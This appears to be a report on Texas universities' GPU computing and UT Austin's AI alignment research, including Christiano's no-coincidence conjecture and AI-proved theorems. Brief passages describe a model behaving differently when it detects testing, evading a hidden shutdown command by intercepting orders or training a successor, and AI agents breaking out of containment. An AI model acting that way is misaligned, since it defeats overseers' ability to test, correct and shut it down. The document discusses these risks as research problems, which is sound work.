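TOP500 also lists only machines with a test result. Horizon was still being assembled when the June list came out, so it had no rank, and A&M's claim was correct. Horizon entered the November list at 24th with a measured 132 petaflops, nearly four times VISION's 34.8. Yarbrough writes that TACC "continues" to host the fastest academic machine, which overlooks VISION's lead in June.

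UT Austin's claim about AI was also premature, because UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* counted more than 4,000 GPUs that the university had acquired for Horizon but not yet installed. In February 2026, Stanzione put TACC's total at about 1,000 GPUs, not far above VISION's 760. Now that Horizon is running, TACC has nearly 5,500, and UT Austin leads A&M by either measure.

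| Machine | In use since | GPUs | Peak 64-bit speed, in petaflops | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontera | 2019 | 360 | 39 (CPUs only) | Researchers nationwide |
| Vista | 2024 | 600, plus 72 added later | 45 (before the addition) | UT System researchers, and others through the federal pilot |
| VISION | 2026 | 760 | 51 | Texas A&M System researchers |
| Horizon, first phase | 2026 | 4,000 | 140 | Researchers nationwide |

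The gap is smaller after accounting for the last column. Most of TACC's GPUs belong to a national facility, so a UT Austin professor who wants time on Horizon competes with applicants from other institutions. The hardware reserved for each university's own researchers is much closer in size, at just over 1,000 GPUs for UT Austin's center and 760 for the whole A&M System, before IGNITE opens.

Both universities have much less computing power than the big technology companies. According to Открытые системы, the research group Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Every university, government and smaller company shared the rest. UT Austin's ambition is modest by comparison, since the university measures the open models it could build against those of other public institutions.

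### The argument that open computing is safer

UT Austin presents its computing power as good for safety as well as science. When the Center for Generative AI opened, Dimakis called open models, open data and peer-reviewed research the "safest way to drive the upcoming AI revolution". The university later argued that training large models from scratch is critical to interpretability, and that releasing them publicly helps ensure their output is trustworthy.

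Researchers who train a model can study it more closely than those who rent a company's model and see only its answers. They have its weights, its training data and copies saved during training, and they can remove part of the data and train again to find out what caused a behavior. With 1,000 GPUs, they can do this for models of a useful size. But having a model's weights isn't enough to explain its behavior, and a model trained at a university may lack the abilities that worry safety researchers in the strongest commercial systems, such as recognizing a test and behaving differently during it.

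Public release helps outside researchers find a model's faults, but nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The university does not mention these drawbacks in its announcements. They matter little for a model that reconstructs MRI scans but would matter a great deal for one that could help someone make a weapon. Dimakis's statement does not distinguish between the two cases.

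A&M focuses more on controlling access. Kellen said that security was the main policy concern for the new clusters and asked whether A&M was properly vetting their users. Vetting protects sensitive research and could keep a dangerous model from being stolen, but it does not affect how a model behaves for authorized users.

Neither university has announced plans to reserve any of this capacity for AI safety research. According to Davidson, the Center for Generative AI's GPUs had supported 25 projects, including video generation, a system to help transplant surgeons, and language models that need less memory and energy. None of her examples is about safety or alignment. TACC chose 11 scientific software projects to shape and test Horizon, and the five described in TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* study galaxies, earthquakes, new materials, subatomic particles and biological molecules.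 A&M's work on resisting attacks comes closest to safety research, though A&M does not say how much time on VISION it gets. Some of TACC's 3,000 projects a year may include safety work under other names, since researchers who study the inside of a language model can apply for GPUs in the same way as those who want to make it faster.

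## Alignment research and the safety community in Texas since 2024

The Theory and Alignment group at UT Austin has little need for this hardware because its members mostly try to prove theorems. Aaronson started it after his leave at OpenAI, with money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work then called Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants, lists the award as $1.65 million over three years.

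When Aaronson announced the grant in 2025, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on the subject. At the end of that year he advertised for more PhD students, and for postdoctoral fellows to start in fall 2026. He also wants the group to be a "theory consulting shop". Anyone in alignment who runs into a problem in theoretical computer science can email it to him, and he may invite them to present it. Some of his students work closely with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded.

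Almost all recent progress in alignment has come from trying methods and seeing what works. Aaronson fears that such methods could stop working on an AI much more capable than the people testing it. A reader of his blog asked why proofs would teach more than engineers' experiments. Aaronson replied that theorists had built the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether they could help with alignment. He expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment. He also repeated an argument Ilya Sutskever made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when the concern is safety.

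### The no-coincidence conjecture

The group's clearest problem, from Christiano, concerns how much anyone can learn by looking inside a neural network. The network in his problem reads 2*n* bits, returns *n* numbers, and has random weights. Each output is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given input makes all *n* outputs negative with probability about 1/2ⁿ. About 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs should therefore do this. For *n* = 10, that is about 1,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the "kill all humans" outcome.

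Now suppose that no input to a particular network has this effect. For a random network that would be an extraordinary coincidence, so it seems there must be a reason. In some networks the reason is easy to see and check. For example, if the last layer adds a huge positive number to the first output, that output is always positive. Christiano conjectures that such a reason always exists and is short enough to check.

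More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a program that takes a network and a proposed explanation, runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, and accepts some explanation for every network with no all-negative output but none for 99% of random networks. The explanation therefore only has to identify something about the network that random networks almost never have, rather than rule out every bad input one by one.

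A single input with an all-negative output would prove the opposite claim. Proving that no such input exists is harder, because the obvious method is to try every input, and there are more than 10⁶⁰ of them for *n* = 100.

If the conjecture is true, a network that never does some otherwise common thing has a structure that explains why, which would be encouraging for interpretability. If it is false, some networks behave in a highly unusual way for no reason that anyone could check. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that we should then expect to find inscrutable circuits inside AI models.

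Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that when a network has the unusual property, it may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Cryptographers know how to hide information in a network's weights on purpose, and for the conjecture to hold, nothing equally opaque could ever arise by chance. He still likes the question because it has an answer, and researchers would learn something new about interpretability either way.

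A proof of the conjecture would show that short explanations exist, but it might not give a practical way to find them. The networks that companies deploy are also trained, so their weights are far from random, and training could make them easier or harder to explain.

### Which random networks make the question meaningful

Christiano first posed the problem for random reversible circuits, which are built from simple logic gates and can be run backward. Mathematicians had proved that such a circuit gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, and the argument that the property is rare depends on this result. Nobody had shown the same for random neural networks. John Dunbar, a UT Austin undergraduate, worked with Aaronson to find out when these networks give nearly independent outputs.

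The answer depends on the activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a deep random network of ReLU neurons, different inputs lead to more and more similar outputs as they pass through the layers, until the network computes nearly the same thing for every input. Such a network will usually have at least one positive output for every input, so the property is common and needs no special explanation.

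Dunbar and Aaronson proved that very wide random networks avoid this problem exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero over the bell curve:

E[σ(*z*)] = 0, where *z* is a standard normal random number

To see why, follow the correlation *k* between the signals that two inputs produce at one layer. They showed that the correlation at the next layer is

*c*₀ + *c*₁*k* + *c*₂*k*² + *c*₃*k*³ + …

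where none of the coefficients is negative and they add up to 1. The first, *c*₀, is the square of the activation function's average divided by the average of its square. If the function's average isn't zero, *c*₀ is positive, and even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. For ReLU, *c*₀ is 1/π, or about 0.32. If the average is zero, *c*₀ disappears. Because the function is nonlinear, some of the weight must fall on *k*² or higher powers, which are smaller than *k*, so the correlation shrinks at every layer.

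ReLU's average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and subtracting that number from its output is enough to fix it. The formula gives these values for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, qualifies without adjustment because its positive and negative halves cancel. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, needs a shift, as ReLU does. Aaronson said in his talk that "the usual sigmoid function" works, but the logistic sigmoid fails because it runs from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. He also misstated ReLU's shift as 1/√π; the paper gives the correct figure.

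If any two inputs give independent outputs, the unusual property is rare. For *n* = 10, the number of all-negative inputs then averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of at most 32. A count of zero would be at least 32 standard deviations below the average, so by Chebyshev's inequality its probability is at most 1 in 1,024, well under the 1% that the conjecture allows.

For most activation functions, the result requires the network's width to grow exponentially with its depth, and engineers don't build networks that way. The proof also relies on an approximation from physics that ignores the smallest effects of finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson call the work a first step, and it leaves Christiano's question open. But theorists can now ask that question about neural networks, which are much closer to real AI systems than reversible circuits are.

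### Other problems for theorists

Aaronson has proposed several other problems, most of them less developed, including one about hidden shutdown commands. Developers might train a model to switch itself off when it receives a secret phrase, and use cryptography to keep the model from finding the phrase in its own weights. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that this kind of hiding is possible for some models, though other researchers have since found technical problems with the argument. Even if the command were perfectly hidden, a model could evade it by wrapping itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown order, or by training a successor that doesn't have the command. Aaronson asks how to define a command that a model could remove only by giving up abilities that are useful to it.

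Eric Neyman of ARC contributed another problem. The full record of a model's training may help researchers understand the model better, but that record is enormous. Neyman asks whether a short digest would always help as much. Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, in which a useful digest exists but computing it seems to require factoring a very large number.

A third problem is generalization to unfamiliar situations, about which there are few theorems. Aaronson argues that alignment is a problem of this kind. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said during testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. Alignment depends on whether the model will act that way after release, or said so only because it knew it was being tested.

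### AHOI and Good Systems

Aaronson is also one of 13 faculty members in UT Austin's AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), which works on alignment and the social effects of AI. Its leaders are Brad Knox, a computer scientist, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher, and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist. According to UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative*, the members include three computer scientists, two linguists, four people with posts in philosophy, and four others who work in economics, journalism, information studies and business analytics. At least seven of the 13 members spoke at an October 2024 workshop on campus, *Language, Mind, and Ethics in AI*.

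Coefficient Giving also funds AHOI, through a grant that UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* announced in November 2025. Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*, describes AHOI as a two-year initiative. Knox wants it to connect academic researchers with the AI safety movement that grew up around effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. He thinks both groups would gain from more contact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the first speakers in AHOI's lecture series, spoke in September 2025 about how to give AI systems safe motivations (Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*).

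Knox's own research is about how an AI should work out what people want from what they do. People sometimes click on something because they are tempted, or because they don't know what they will get. Designers of recommendation systems often assume that people click on whatever they value most, and a system that maximizes clicks will then serve material that its users later regret.

The same difficulty affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models in which people choose the better of two outputs and an algorithm infers a goal from their choices. The algorithm needs a model of how people choose. Someone comparing two videos of a robot might prefer the one that ended better or the one in which the robot made better decisions, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong reason will learn the wrong goal. Knox's team has proposed new models of how people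 form preferences. Wolman reports that the team also found that instructions can guide people toward a particular model, which makes their answers easier for a matching algorithm to interpret. This approach assumes that people are trying to help, and it would not reveal a capable AI model that was hiding its aims.

Knox also works in Good Systems, UT Austin's older and broader program on ethical AI, where he leads a theme on alignment and safety. The theme's three projects are about designing goals for AI systems, identifying harmful traits in AI companions, and building a recommender that helps people use their devices as they intend to. Most of Good Systems is further from the concerns of Aaronson's group. UT Austin's *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants* describes six new projects meant to make AI fair, transparent and accountable, each receiving up to $50,000 for a year. Together they would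 receive at most $300,000, a little over half of what Aaronson's grant provides in an average year.

### How large the community is

The alignment community seems small at most Texas universities, but UT Austin has an unusual number of professors interested in the subject. AHOI lists 13 members, which overstates the effort because some of them work on alignment only part-time. Aaronson still works on quantum computing, and Peter Stone, another member, works on robots.

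Less evidence is available about students. UT Austin's *Safety Education*, a September 2026 list of student organizations and their required safety training, includes Austin AI Alignment and an effective altruism group. Officers of both had completed the training, which suggests the groups are active, but the list doesn't give their sizes or confirm their registration.

No student AI safety group at Texas A&M is easy to find, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a small club can meet for years without a public website. This count does not include Rice. Texas A&M was an early member of the federal AI Safety Institute Consortium, along with more than 200 organizations including OpenAI, Google and MIT, according to the university's *Making AI Safer* (2024). Membership shows an interest in AI safety but not how much research A&M does on it.

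Austin has had several public events on AI safety. The AI Safety Awareness Foundation advertised a free workshop at a city library in 2025, and its local group offered hands-on practice in technical safety research. In February 2026, Aaronson (2026) invited anyone in the area to a talk by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. UT Austin lists a policy debate on catastrophic AI risk at its LBJ School of Public Affairs. These events show local interest in the subject, but not how many people keep working on it afterward.

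The student group at Georgia Tech, another large public university, shows what a well-developed program looks like. Georgia Tech says that more than 70 students take part in its introductory fellowship each semester. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective* counts about 80 people accepted in fall 2025 and 89 in spring 2026, including some who weren't students. Many dropped out, and the technical groups ended at about half their starting size. The organizers count 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 have gone on to paid fellowships or jobs in AI safety.

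Those organizers also complain that too few professors work on AI safety, which leaves students without an obvious next step after the fellowship. UT Austin may have the opposite problem, since it has professors who could supervise such students but no public record of a student program on Georgia Tech's scale.

Funding is the clearest weakness. Coefficient Giving supports both Aaronson's group and AHOI, and both awards are temporary. If the funder changed its priorities, UT Austin's two main alignment efforts could lose this funding at about the same time.

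### What human theorists can still add

Aaronson came to see the problem as much more urgent in 2026. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written that September, he recalled that skeptical computer scientists 20 years earlier would have promised to start worrying once AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened, and Aaronson thought that honest skeptics had to keep their promise. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes.

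This goes further than his 2022 "Reform" position. He concedes a point about which problem matters most, but still sees enormous uncertainty about how things will turn out. He also wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to, and that he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers. Both statements are awkward for a group that recruits students to prove theorems about alignment.

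In November an AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its value varies substantially from input to input, some bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*.

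They cared about this because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial of this kind, whose degree is at most twice the number of bits the algorithm looks up. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by repeatedly looking up the most influential remaining bit until the answer hardly depends on the rest. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't save more than a polynomial factor in lookups on most inputs. The result doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which relies on highly regular data.

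The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture, showing that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson wrote that he was satisfied to have been right but disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. He thought they very likely would have with a few more years.

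This could suggest that his group's main skill has lost its value, since anyone with a precisely stated problem can now take it to an AI instead of a theory consulting shop. Other results support the same conclusion. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released, on the same day in November, a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation. He also describes a new algorithm for a classic network problem. Its human authors credited AI with all the main ideas, and they had checked the work and made it clearer.

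Alignment theorists often lack a precisely stated problem. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper is useful mainly because it identifies the networks for which Christiano's question makes sense. Nobody has yet found a mathematical statement of what it would mean for an AI to be safe. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but if an AI supplied a proof of its own safety, people would still have to judge whether the theorem described the danger they care about.

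They would also have to understand it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have already written an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Other proofs are harder to read. In October, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a UT Austin computer scientist who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward proving it for many years. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

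People may not keep even these jobs for long. Moshkovitz used OpenAI's own model to piece together claims scattered across the paper, and a model that can explain proofs may soon be good at choosing problems too. More hopefully, she predicts that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out. UT Austin has since listed a talk by her on the result, titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".
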